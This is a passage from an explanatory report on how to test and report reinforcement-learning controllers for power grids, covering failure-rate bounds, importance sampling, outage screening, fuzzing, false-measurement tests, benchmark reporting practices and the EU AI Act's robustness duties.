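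If a controller fails in a share *p* of scenarios, the chance that it completes *n* independent scenarios is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

| Independent scenarios, all completed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
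| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A controller that completes all 24 scenarios, the number used in the 2020 competition, could therefore still cause a blackout in one week out of nine. Some recent tests are smaller. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) tests a controller on five unseen weeks, and the controller completed all five on a 14-substation grid. This is evidence that it outperforms a PPO controller that survived an average of 1,679 of 2,017 steps, but a failure rate of up to 45% remains plausible.

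One blackout in 24 scenarios raises the upper bound from 11.7% to 18.3%. To establish a bound of 1%, a team needs 473 scenarios if it allows for one blackout and 299 if it allows for none. If the team repairs the controller after a blackout, it is testing a new controller, so it must restart the count on new scenarios.

Even a 1% weekly failure rate is high for a grid controller, because it means a 41% chance of at least one blackout in a year. To show that blackouts happen less than once in ten years, a tester would need about 1,560 independent weeks without a failure.

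The bound also applies only to independent scenarios drawn at random from future operation. Running each of 24 weeks with ten evaluation seeds appears to give a bound of 1.2%, but the 240 runs still cover only 24 weeks. Deliberately choosing hard scenarios may instead make the bound cautious.

### How bad the next training run could be

The same calculation applies to training runs. If a team trains *n* controllers, the chance that none of them comes from the worst 5% of controllers the method could produce is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which drops below 5% at *n* = 59. With 59 runs, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of retrained controllers will beat the worst one seen.

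| Training runs | Share of future controllers that will beat the worst run, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 30 | at least 90% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

This is a one-sided tolerance interval. As runs accumulate, a tolerance interval settles on the range that contains the chosen share of controllers, whereas a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width. This interval is valid whatever the shape of the distribution, but only while the method, the training data and the test stay the same, so it doesn't apply if an operator retrains next year on a changed grid.

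*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends tolerance intervals when the behaviour of each controller matters. For DQN on a task where a weak car must climb a hill, it uses 50 runs to compute two-sided intervals that cover 90% of controllers. Such an interval needs at least 46 runs, so with 50 the interval spans nearly the whole observed range.

Short episodes can hide how bad the worst runs are. On the same hill-climbing task, the paper compares limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Short limits made the average look better and the runs look more alike, because a controller that got stuck lost only a few hundred points before the episode ended. A survival rate limits losses in a similar way, since a controller that collapses loses at most the rest of the scenario.

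### Sampling dangerous scenarios and correcting for it

Testing a controller on thousands of random weeks wastes most of the effort on weeks without danger. With importance sampling, a tester can run more of the dangerous weeks and then reweight the results to correct for oversampling them.

Suppose storms occur in 2% of weeks, and a hypothetical controller fails, resulting in a blackout, in 30% of storm weeks and 0.01% of other weeks. Its true failure rate is then 0.61% of weeks. A test of 200 randomly chosen weeks has about a 29% chance of showing no failures. If the tester instead runs 100 storm weeks and 100 ordinary weeks, the controller will fail in about 30 of them. The raw failure rate is then 15%, roughly 25 times the true rate.

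To correct for oversampling storms, the tester weights each result by the scenario's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. A storm week gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and an ordinary week 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. Thirty storm failures in 200 test weeks then give an estimated failure rate of 30 × 0.04/200 = 0.6%. The standard error is 0.13 percentage points, and a test that sampled weeks at random would need about 3,400 weeks to match it. The estimate is still fragile, because a single failure in an ordinary week would add 0.98 points and more than double it.

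In practice, the tester often doesn't know which scenarios are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict this from failures of earlier versions of the controller. Those versions fail much more often, so they provide enough examples to learn from. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Generate a scenario and let the network predict its failure probability *f*.
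2. Keep the scenario with probability √f, and otherwise discard it without running the controller.
3. Run the controller on the scenarios kept, and count each failure as 1/√f.
4. Average these counts and multiply by the mean of √f over many generated scenarios.

The square root gives the most precise estimate when the predictions are right. Wrong predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as *f* is never zero where the controller can fail. The table compares this method with random testing on two tasks: driving a simulated racing car and keeping a humanoid standing. The upper rows give the median over five controllers.

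| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

Training the humanoid controller took about 300,000 episodes, so a random test of that length could easily have missed its failures. Random testing was also a poor way to choose between controllers. Of 50 versions of the humanoid controller, 36 never failed in random testing, so they tied. Guided testing picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen.

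The method depends on early and late versions of the controller failing in similar ways. If the finished controller has a new weakness that the network rates as harmless, a limited test will usually miss it and underestimate the failure rate. Replaying the scenarios that caused failures in training has the same flaw. Replaying found failures quickly for most of the humanoid controllers, but one controller had learned to handle every replayed case and still failed elsewhere.

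*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that classical importance sampling needs a known probability for each scenario, which realistic test systems rarely provide. The four steps above don't need that probability explicitly, but the generator must still produce scenarios as often as they occur in reality. A grid generator might match those frequencies reasonably well for demand and weather. But nobody knows how often an attacker would disconnect a particular line, so a failure rate measured against a simulated opponent applies only to that opponent.

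### Screening every combination of outages

Grid engineers have long used contingency screening, which tests a list of possible equipment failures one by one. In an N-k screen, the list contains every combination of *k* lost lines. The number of cases grows quickly with *k*. A grid with 20 lines has 20 single outages, 190 pairs and 15,504 combinations of five.

In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) applied such a screen to a learned Grid2Op controller with separate networks for normal and critical conditions. They raised the load by 25% and let an opponent attack at every step. The table gives the average survival over all combinations of each size.

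| Lines lost at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 95.10 | 98.97 | 99.05 | 99.13 | 99.11 |
| No controller | 70.20 | 37.45 | 15.28 | 4.56 | 0.93 |

The controller clearly helps under these conditions, but its lowest figure is for single outages, the most common kind in real operation. An average over all the cases would hide this, because every combination would count equally and combinations of five would outnumber single outages by 775 to one.

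To turn a screen into a failure probability, the tester has to multiply each case's failure rate by the probability of that case and add up the results. If each of the 20 lines were out independently 0.1% of the time, exactly one line would be out about 2% of the time, two lines 0.02%, and five lines about once in 65 billion checks. Storms make simultaneous outages far more likely than this, so the probabilities need to come from outage records. Even without these probabilities, a screen covers every case on its list and shows which outages the controller fails to handle.

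### Searching for failures

Other tests look for failures without a complete list. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, which searches for individual failures, from formal verification, which proves correctness, and from estimating a failure probability. One falsification method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way a system could fail. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists collision avoidance systems for aircraft among the method's earliest applications. It adds that stress tests can't guarantee performance because they don't cover every possible scenario.

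*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing and a related sampling method found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system, while random simulation found none.

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, comes from software security. It makes small changes to existing test cases, runs the controller on them and keeps the changed cases that look promising. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three tasks: a hill-climbing car, a two-legged robot and a simulated car in city traffic. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. They counted a crash only if another, more reliable controller could complete the same test case, which excluded impossible cases.

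The two-legged robot fell in 1.6% of 1,000 random test cases. The table shows what each method found with the same controller.

| Method | Test cases run | Distinct crashes | Crashes per test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81% |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32% |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56% |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.04% |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14% |
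| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32% |

The values in the last column vary more than fivefold for the same controller because they reflect how each method searches. Only random testing estimates how often the robot falls, and only if the random test cases resemble actual use. The number of crashes also depends on computing speed and on what counts as a distinct crash. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as distinct if they had different starting cases or different movements.

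Many crashes can come from a few weaknesses. In city traffic, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. Different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting cases. Results also vary from run to run. In city traffic, MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes, with a standard deviation of 55% of the mean, so a single fuzzing run is a poor basis for ranking two controllers.

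A falling crash count doesn't prove that a controller has become safer. Kang and colleagues retrained the robot on the crashes that QDFuzz had found. QDFuzz then found 41.5% fewer, but the failure rate on the 1,000 random cases went from 1.6% to 1.9%. That increase could be chance, but the random cases show no sign of a 41.5% improvement. Three other methods (MDPFuzz, SeqDivFuzz and random testing) found more crashes than before. Retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, reduced the count for all six methods. A team that repairs a controller with one search method should check the result with random scenarios and a different method.

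### False measurements

A controller can fail even when the grid is working normally if it receives wrong information. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, built a test for this in Grid2Op, partly in response to the robustness requirements of the European AI Act. The test changes the measurements the controller receives but not the grid itself. Robustness means that performance holds up under these changes, and resilience means that it recovers afterwards.

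The test uses three kinds of disturbance. The mildest imitates faulty sensors. At each step, it has a set probability of changing one measurement, which it sets to zero in a fifth of cases and otherwise multiplies by a random factor. The change lasts half an hour on average. A stronger disturbance estimates how each input affects the controller's preferences, then shifts the measurements by up to 10% to make the best action look worse. Monitoring software may not detect shifts this small. The third is a reinforcement-learning attacker that learns when and how to interfere. It can shift measurements by calculated amounts or replace up to three of them with zero or a very large number.

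Tjhay and colleagues tested Lehna and colleagues' learned controller on a 14-substation grid and averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to four weeks each.

| Disturbance | Steps survived, compared with normal | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Steps for the grid's state to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults, 20% chance per step | about 95% | 6.1 | 331 |
| Calculated shifts at every step | above 90% | 1.7 | 452 |
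| Learned attacker | below 30% | 53.4 | 1,057 |

Recovery time is the time from the point where the grid's state differs most from an undisturbed run to the point where it is closest again. After interference from the learned attacker, recovery took more than three and a half days of simulated time. A collapsed grid can't recover, so recovery times are meaningful only when reported alongside survival.

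A tester who had tried only the first two disturbances would have called this controller robust. A good result against an attacker may mean the attacker was weak, so a report should describe the attacker's abilities and how long it trained. The 30% figure assumes that an attacker with access to the measurements is always present, so it isn't a probability of failure. The results also come from a single trained controller.

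### Conditions that change after installation

Every failure rate in this section applies to conditions like those in the test. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) argue that running a finished controller for repeated episodes, as in the measures of Chan and colleagues, is unlikely to reveal how it copes with large changes in its surroundings. In their hypothetical example, three controllers have the same average performance over a series of increasingly unfamiliar episodes. One stays level, while another starts highest and ends lowest. The average hides this decline, which would matter to anyone who keeps the controller running.

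If the tester controls when the change happens, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend running the controller twice with the same seeds and introducing the change halfway through one run. The effect is

(after − before)<sub>changed run</sub> − (after − before)<sub>unchanged run</sub>.

In a deterministic simulator, runs with and without a change are identical until the change occurs, so any later difference comes from the change. If the tester can't control when the change occurs, one suggestion is to forecast the trend in performance with 99% prediction intervals. This forecast assumes that the recent trend will continue, and a sudden failure would violate that assumption.

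A test that finds no effect should be interpreted as cautiously as a test without blackouts. *FLARE* changed the network layout, the share of local generation and the load, and every 95% interval for the effects of these changes included zero. *FLARE* warns that this doesn't prove robustness to other changes. As in a comparison of two controllers, the tester should also check whether an effect at the worse end of the interval would be acceptable.

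In one experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues took five PPO controllers that cooperated in a simulated power system and replaced some of them with controllers from another training run, whose group had scored similarly. Replacing one or two made little difference, but replacing three sharply reduced performance. Replacing just one with an untrained controller reduced it even more. Controllers from groups with similar scores may therefore not be interchangeable, and an operator who plans to replace them one at a time should test the mixed groups as well as the old and new ones.

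## What infrastructure studies report and what they should report

To judge whether one controller really beats another, a reader needs to know how many training runs were done, how much the results varied between runs, and which scenarios were used for each score. Many studies leave out at least one of these. The most systematic count of these omissions comes from computer-network security, and two power-grid benchmarks show how reporting has developed in electricity research.

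### Sixty-six studies in cybersecurity

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 studies that apply deep reinforcement learning to tasks such as defending networks, detecting intrusions and finding software flaws. They chose these from 1,603 search results, keeping studies whose main contribution was applying the technique to security and that had either appeared at a leading venue or averaged more than ten citations a year. Two reviewers checked each study for 11 methodological faults and marked each fault as present, partly present or absent. They agreed on 81.5% of the verdicts and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict when the evidence was unclear.

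One of the 11 faults is failing to examine how performance varies across several trained controllers.

| What the study reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of multiple runs or their variation | 38 | 57.6% |
| Some consideration of variation | 6 | 9.1% |
| Several runs, with an analysis of their variation | 22 | 33.3% |

Of the 66 studies, 44 (66.7%) did not sufficiently consider variation. Only 21 listed all their training settings, so other researchers would struggle to repeat the training and supply the missing runs.

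These shares describe prominent studies in one field and are not estimates for power, water or transport. They also describe only how studies report their work, so a study with a single training run may still have reached the right conclusion. McFadden and colleagues do not publish their assessments of individual papers, to avoid singling out researchers, so nobody else can check the count.

They recommend training at least five controllers, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Journal reviewers can easily enforce a fixed minimum, but the number a comparison needs depends on how large the performance difference is relative to the spread between runs.

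### Overlapping intervals

McFadden and colleagues also ran their own experiments, most of them with 20 training runs per version. Two of these tested controllers that search websites for security flaws. The first compared a published controller with a version given a more detailed description of its own attack. The second compared training only on websites that accept any input with training on a mixture that includes websites that filter suspicious input. The table shows the share of flaws found, with 95% intervals. The p-values follow from those intervals if the runs are independent.

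| Comparison | First version | Second version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original against detailed description | 75.2% (59.4 to 90.9) | 85.3% (76.7 to 94.0) | 0.25 |
| Unfiltered against mixed training, tested on filtered sites | 29.8% (22.9 to 36.8) | 41.1% (33.9 to 48.4) | 0.02 |
| Unfiltered against mixed training, tested on unfiltered sites | 88.7% (85.5 to 91.9) | 88.5% (85.4 to 91.6) | 0.93 |

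McFadden and colleagues call the first improvement significant, but it could easily be due to chance, because the interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 28 percentage points. The gap in the second row is almost the same size but much better supported, because the runs varied less. The intervals overlap in both rows, so readers can't use overlap to decide whether two methods differ.

The more detailed description may still have made training more consistent. The standard deviation between runs fell from about 34 to 18 points, a change that comparing means would not show.

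The last two rows also show that easy scenarios can hide a difference between training methods. On unfiltered sites, both methods found nearly nine in ten flaws, and they could be told apart only on the harder sites.

In another experiment, controllers defended a simulated network of 13 computers. One attacker headed directly for the most important server, while the other tried to take over the whole network on the way. The best possible score is zero, and all other scores are negative.

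| Trained against | Tested against direct attacker | Tested against roaming attacker | Tested against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Roaming attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

A study that trained and tested only against the direct attacker would report −19.0 and miss the drop to −104.1. In the mixed test, controllers trained against both attackers scored 1.2 points higher on average than those trained only against the direct attacker, but the 95% intervals extend about 6 and 9 points either side of the two means. The results therefore only partly support McFadden and colleagues' conclusion that training against both attackers also gives the best result in the mixed test.

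The order of moves affected scores as much as the attacker did. Controllers trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 when they moved first and −72.7 when the attacker did. Reports should state simulator rules such as move order alongside the scores.

### RL2Grid

Marchesini and colleagues built RL2Grid to give researchers a common set of power-grid tasks. Their main results cover three algorithms on four grids, with five training runs for each combination. The learning curves show survival smoothed over the last 500 episodes, and the tables give the average survival rate at convergence, when scores should have levelled off.

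The paper describes no separate test of the finished controllers, so the scores in the tables seem to come from training, while the algorithms were still changing the networks' weights and trying out actions. It also describes no held-out test scenarios, so some of each score may come from overfitting to the training data. The team had chosen the available actions by simulating them for 72 hours and ranking them by survival, but the paper does not explain whether those simulations used the training scenarios.

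The learning curves show a band of one standard error either side of the mean. With five runs, this band contains the true mean only about 63% of the time if scores are normally distributed, and a 95% interval would be 2.8 times as wide. The tables give no measure of spread.

Each run stopped after 48 hours, so methods with hand-written rules, which need more computation per step, completed far fewer training steps. They still usually scored higher, which strengthens the evidence for the rules. The ranking of the algorithms themselves is less reliable, because it reflects how much each one learned in 48 hours on that hardware. Marchesini and colleagues write that some scores were lower than they expected and that they plan longer runs with better settings.

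One conclusion in Marchesini and colleagues' paper depends on the size of the grid. They tested two rules that take over when no line is near its limit. One takes no action, and the other gradually restores the original layout. Each cell below gives the survival rate with the do-nothing rule, then with the restoring rule.

| Grid | DQN | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 86%, 74% | 99%, 97% | 56%, 16% |
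| 36 substations, with unplanned outages | 14%, 19% | 17%, 29% | 10%, 13% |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 17%, 18% | 13%, 18% | 18%, 19% |
| 118 substations, with unplanned outages | 19%, 27% | 18%, 28% | 15%, 19% |

The paper suggests that taking no action works better than restoring the layout. That holds for all three algorithms on the smallest grid, but restoring the layout scored higher in all nine comparisons on the larger grids. Without the spread between runs, a reader can't tell whether any single difference, such as 17% against 18%, is more than noise. Nine results in the same direction would be unlikely by chance (about 0.4% if the comparisons were independent), although comparisons on the same grid may be correlated.

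### Its multi-agent successor

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to grids in which several learned controllers each run their own area. The reporting improved in some respects.

| | RL2Grid | MARL2GRID-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per method | 5 | 5 |
| Uncertainty on learning curves | One standard error | 95% bootstrap interval |
| Uncertainty in the main results tables | None | None |
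| Data behind those tables | Survival at convergence, apparently in training | Two years of test data |
| Do-nothing baseline in those tables | No | Yes |

The new study does not explain how it separated the two test years from the training data. On the 14-substation grid, its best method, MAPPO, survived 84% of steps in training and 79% in the test. If the test years were new to the controllers, this small drop is good evidence that they had learned more than the training scenarios.

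Some results look worse when compared with a do-nothing baseline. On the 118-substation grid, where controllers adjusted power generation, the algorithm MASAC survived 25% of steps, compared with 29% for doing nothing and 34% for a simple rule that reconnects lines. RL2Grid's tables report survival rates such as 17% and 25% without either baseline.

Training length also reversed a ranking. After 3 million steps on the 118-substation grid, MAPPO was ahead of a single PPO controller for the whole grid. PPO needed about 10 million steps to reach its best performance, and then led by 67% to 58% in the test. An operator with a fixed computing budget might choose differently from one who can train until scores level off, so a report should give results at both training lengths.

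The same algorithm can also score very differently in the two benchmarks. Plain PPO survived 74% of steps on the 14-substation grid in RL2Grid and 38% in MARL2GRID-TR. The studies used different reward weights, discount factors and evaluation data, so the algorithm's name and the grid's size are not enough to identify a result.

### Seven steps from claim to published data

A team can avoid most of these problems by making its decisions in a fixed order.

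1. **State the claim.** It should say whether it concerns one controller or a training method, and name the score, the kind of future conditions and the smallest gap that would matter. An example is "controllers from this method survive at least 5 percentage points more steps, on average, than the rule-based controller in ordinary winter weeks".
2. **Fix the scenarios and the selection rule.** The team divides the scenarios into training, validation and final test sets, keeping neighbouring weeks together so that one cold spell does not appear in two sets. It also records the simulator version, the opponent's settings, the tuning budget and the rule for choosing a checkpoint and a controller.
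3. **Run a pilot.** For example, five controllers on 20 validation scenarios with two evaluation seeds each take 200 test episodes. These give a first estimate of every variance component. The estimate for training seeds will be rough, so the team should also plan for a larger value.
4. **Divide the computing time between training seeds and scenarios.** The pilot's variances and the cost of a training run determine the best split.
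5. **Test strong baselines on the same scenarios.** These include doing nothing, choosing actions at random and the best available rule-based controller, with the same list of actions and a comparable tuning effort. In an experiment by McFadden and colleagues on disguising malicious software, random choices already performed well, so the design of the actions explained much of the learned controllers' success.
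6. **Retest the chosen controller on unused scenarios.** The baseline should run on them too. The team does this once and reports the result even if it is disappointing, because retrying would bring back selection bias.
7. **Publish every score.** Each row of the data file covers one test episode, with the training seed, scenario, evaluation seed, score and time of any collapse. Ten controllers on 100 scenarios produce only 1,000 rows.

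For the fourth step, suppose that one training run costs as much as *T* test episodes and that the whole budget is worth *K* episodes. Training n<sub>s</sub> controllers and testing each once on n<sub>m</sub> scenarios then costs n<sub>s</sub>(T + n<sub>m</sub>). For a claim about a method's average in future operation, the standard error is smallest when

n<sub>m</sub> = √[ (K σ²<sub>scenario</sub> + T(σ²<sub>seed×scenario</sub> + σ²<sub>noise</sub>)) / σ²<sub>seed</sub> ],

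and the rest of the budget pays for n<sub>s</sub> = K / (T + n<sub>m</sub>) controllers. More variation between scenarios calls for more scenarios, and more variation between training seeds calls for more controllers. With the variance components of the invented example used in earlier sections, T = 100 and K = 2,000, the best design has about 114 scenarios and nine controllers. The table compares three designs that use the whole budget.

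| Controllers | Scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.038 |

Using ten controllers and 100 scenarios is practically as good as using the exact optimum. But putting nearly all the computing time into training would make the standard error more than a third larger.

When two methods are tested on the same scenarios, the formula uses half the variance of the true gap between them across scenarios in place of σ²<sub>scenario</sub>. If that gap has a standard deviation of 0.15, the same budget per method is best spent on about 12 controllers and 66 scenarios. The formula doesn't apply to claims about a fixed scenario set, where the number of scenarios is already set and the remaining budget should go to training seeds.

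### The same results in one line and in a table

Suppose a team trains a method five times and tests the controllers on six weeks without an opponent. The controllers make no random choices, so repeating a test would give the same result. The team summarises the experiment in one line:

"Our method survives 96% of steps, compared with 88% for the rule-based controller."

The full results, also invented, give the survival rate in each week as a percentage.

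| Controller | Jan | Mar | May | Jul | Sep | Nov | Mean | Weeks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 68 | 89 | 3 |
| Seed 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 96 | 5 |
| Seed 3 | 64 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 60 | 85 | 2 |
| Seed 4 | 12 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 36 | 22 | 50 | 2 |
| Seed 5 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 72 | 90 | 3 |
| Mean of the five seeds | 66 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 60 | 82 | 3 |
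| Rule-based controller | 70 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 78 | 88 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 45 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 27 | 57 | 2 |

The 96% comes from the best of five controllers. The method's average is 82%, 6 points below the rule-based controller, and one training run produced a controller worse than doing nothing. The May and July weeks don't help compare the controllers, because the grid survives them without any intervention.

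The table also shows that the controller from seed 2 completed five weeks and the rule-based controller only two, a favorable result that the one-line version leaves out. This difference matters more to an operator than 8 points of average survival.

A reader can also run an analysis of variance on the 30 learned-controller scores, which gives standard deviations of about 17 points for training seeds, 15 for weeks and 15 for their interaction. The standard error of the method's average is 8 points for these six weeks and 10 points for future operation. The usual 95% interval for these six weeks runs from 59 to 105%. A survival rate can't exceed 100%, so the bell-curve assumption fails, and the team should print the five seed means instead of relying on the interval.

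The team then selects the controller from seed 2 and runs it on 24 unused weeks, where it survives 91% of steps and the rule-based controller 87%. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated week by week, runs from −2 to 10 points. A fair summary fits into two sentences:

"Five training runs produced controllers that survived between 50% and 96% of steps (mean 82%), compared with 88% for the rule-based controller. On 24 held-out weeks, the selected controller survived 91% of steps, 4 percentage points more than the rule-based controller (95% interval −2 to 10)."

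### Claims for a small budget

Many teams object that simulation and training take too much computing time for 20 runs per method, and the experiments in *MARL2GRID-TR* did take about 120,000 processor hours. Teams can make room for more runs by testing on fewer tasks. RL2Grid's main table for layout changes covers nine versions of the algorithms on four grids, with five runs of each version on each grid, for a total of 180 training runs. The same number would allow 20 runs of all nine versions on one grid. A benchmark has good reason to cover many tasks, but a paper that claims one method is better than another usually gains more from extra runs on fewer tasks.

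A team that can't afford more runs can make a weaker claim.

| What the team can afford | What the results can support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One controller on many scenarios | The performance of that controller, with an upper bound on its failure rate | Whether another training run would work as well |
| Three controllers per method | That the method can produce a working controller | The order of methods with similar scores |
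| Five controllers per method | A gap of about two standard deviations or more | Small improvements and rare failed runs |
| Many controllers on a small grid | The spread between training runs on that grid | The spread on a large grid |

The first row is often enough for an operator who has already chosen a controller to install.

Small studies are also more useful if other teams can add to them. If four laboratories each train five controllers with the same code, settings and scenarios, their published scores can be combined into a study of 20 runs. A team that publishes its trained weights lets others test the same controllers on new scenarios without repeating the training.

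### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy and robustness requirements for some infrastructure controllers. It places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says include AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

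The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified that a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's introduction, systems intended only for purposes such as optimising performance or making a service more efficient do not have a safety purpose. A controller that only reduces a building's energy bill may therefore fall outside the rules. A controller that changes the layout of a transmission grid is harder to classify, because its developer could describe it as optimisation even though its failure could cause a blackout.

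Draft guidelines from the European Commission give examples of high-risk systems. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists one that adjusts traffic lights to observed traffic and one that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor stability.

The duties are general. Under *Article 15* of the Act, as reproduced on a European Commission page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans. If a system keeps learning after installation, its developer must limit the risk that biased outputs distort its future inputs.

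Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and does not mention training runs, seeds or test scenarios. The provider in the invented example could use its data to justify declaring a survival rate of 96%, 91% or 82%. The 91% from the retest best suits a customer who receives that one controller. If the provider plans to retrain the controller every year, the range from 50% to 96% is also relevant, because the next version may perform very differently.

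These duties will apply to the infrastructure uses described above from 2 December 2027. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI systems in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The passage that explains this exemption does not mention retraining, so it leaves open whether a controller with the same code and new weights has the same design.

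Detailed test methods could come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Providers preparing for December 2027 therefore had no published harmonised standard for measuring accuracy or robustness, so they had to choose and justify their own numbers of training runs and scenarios.
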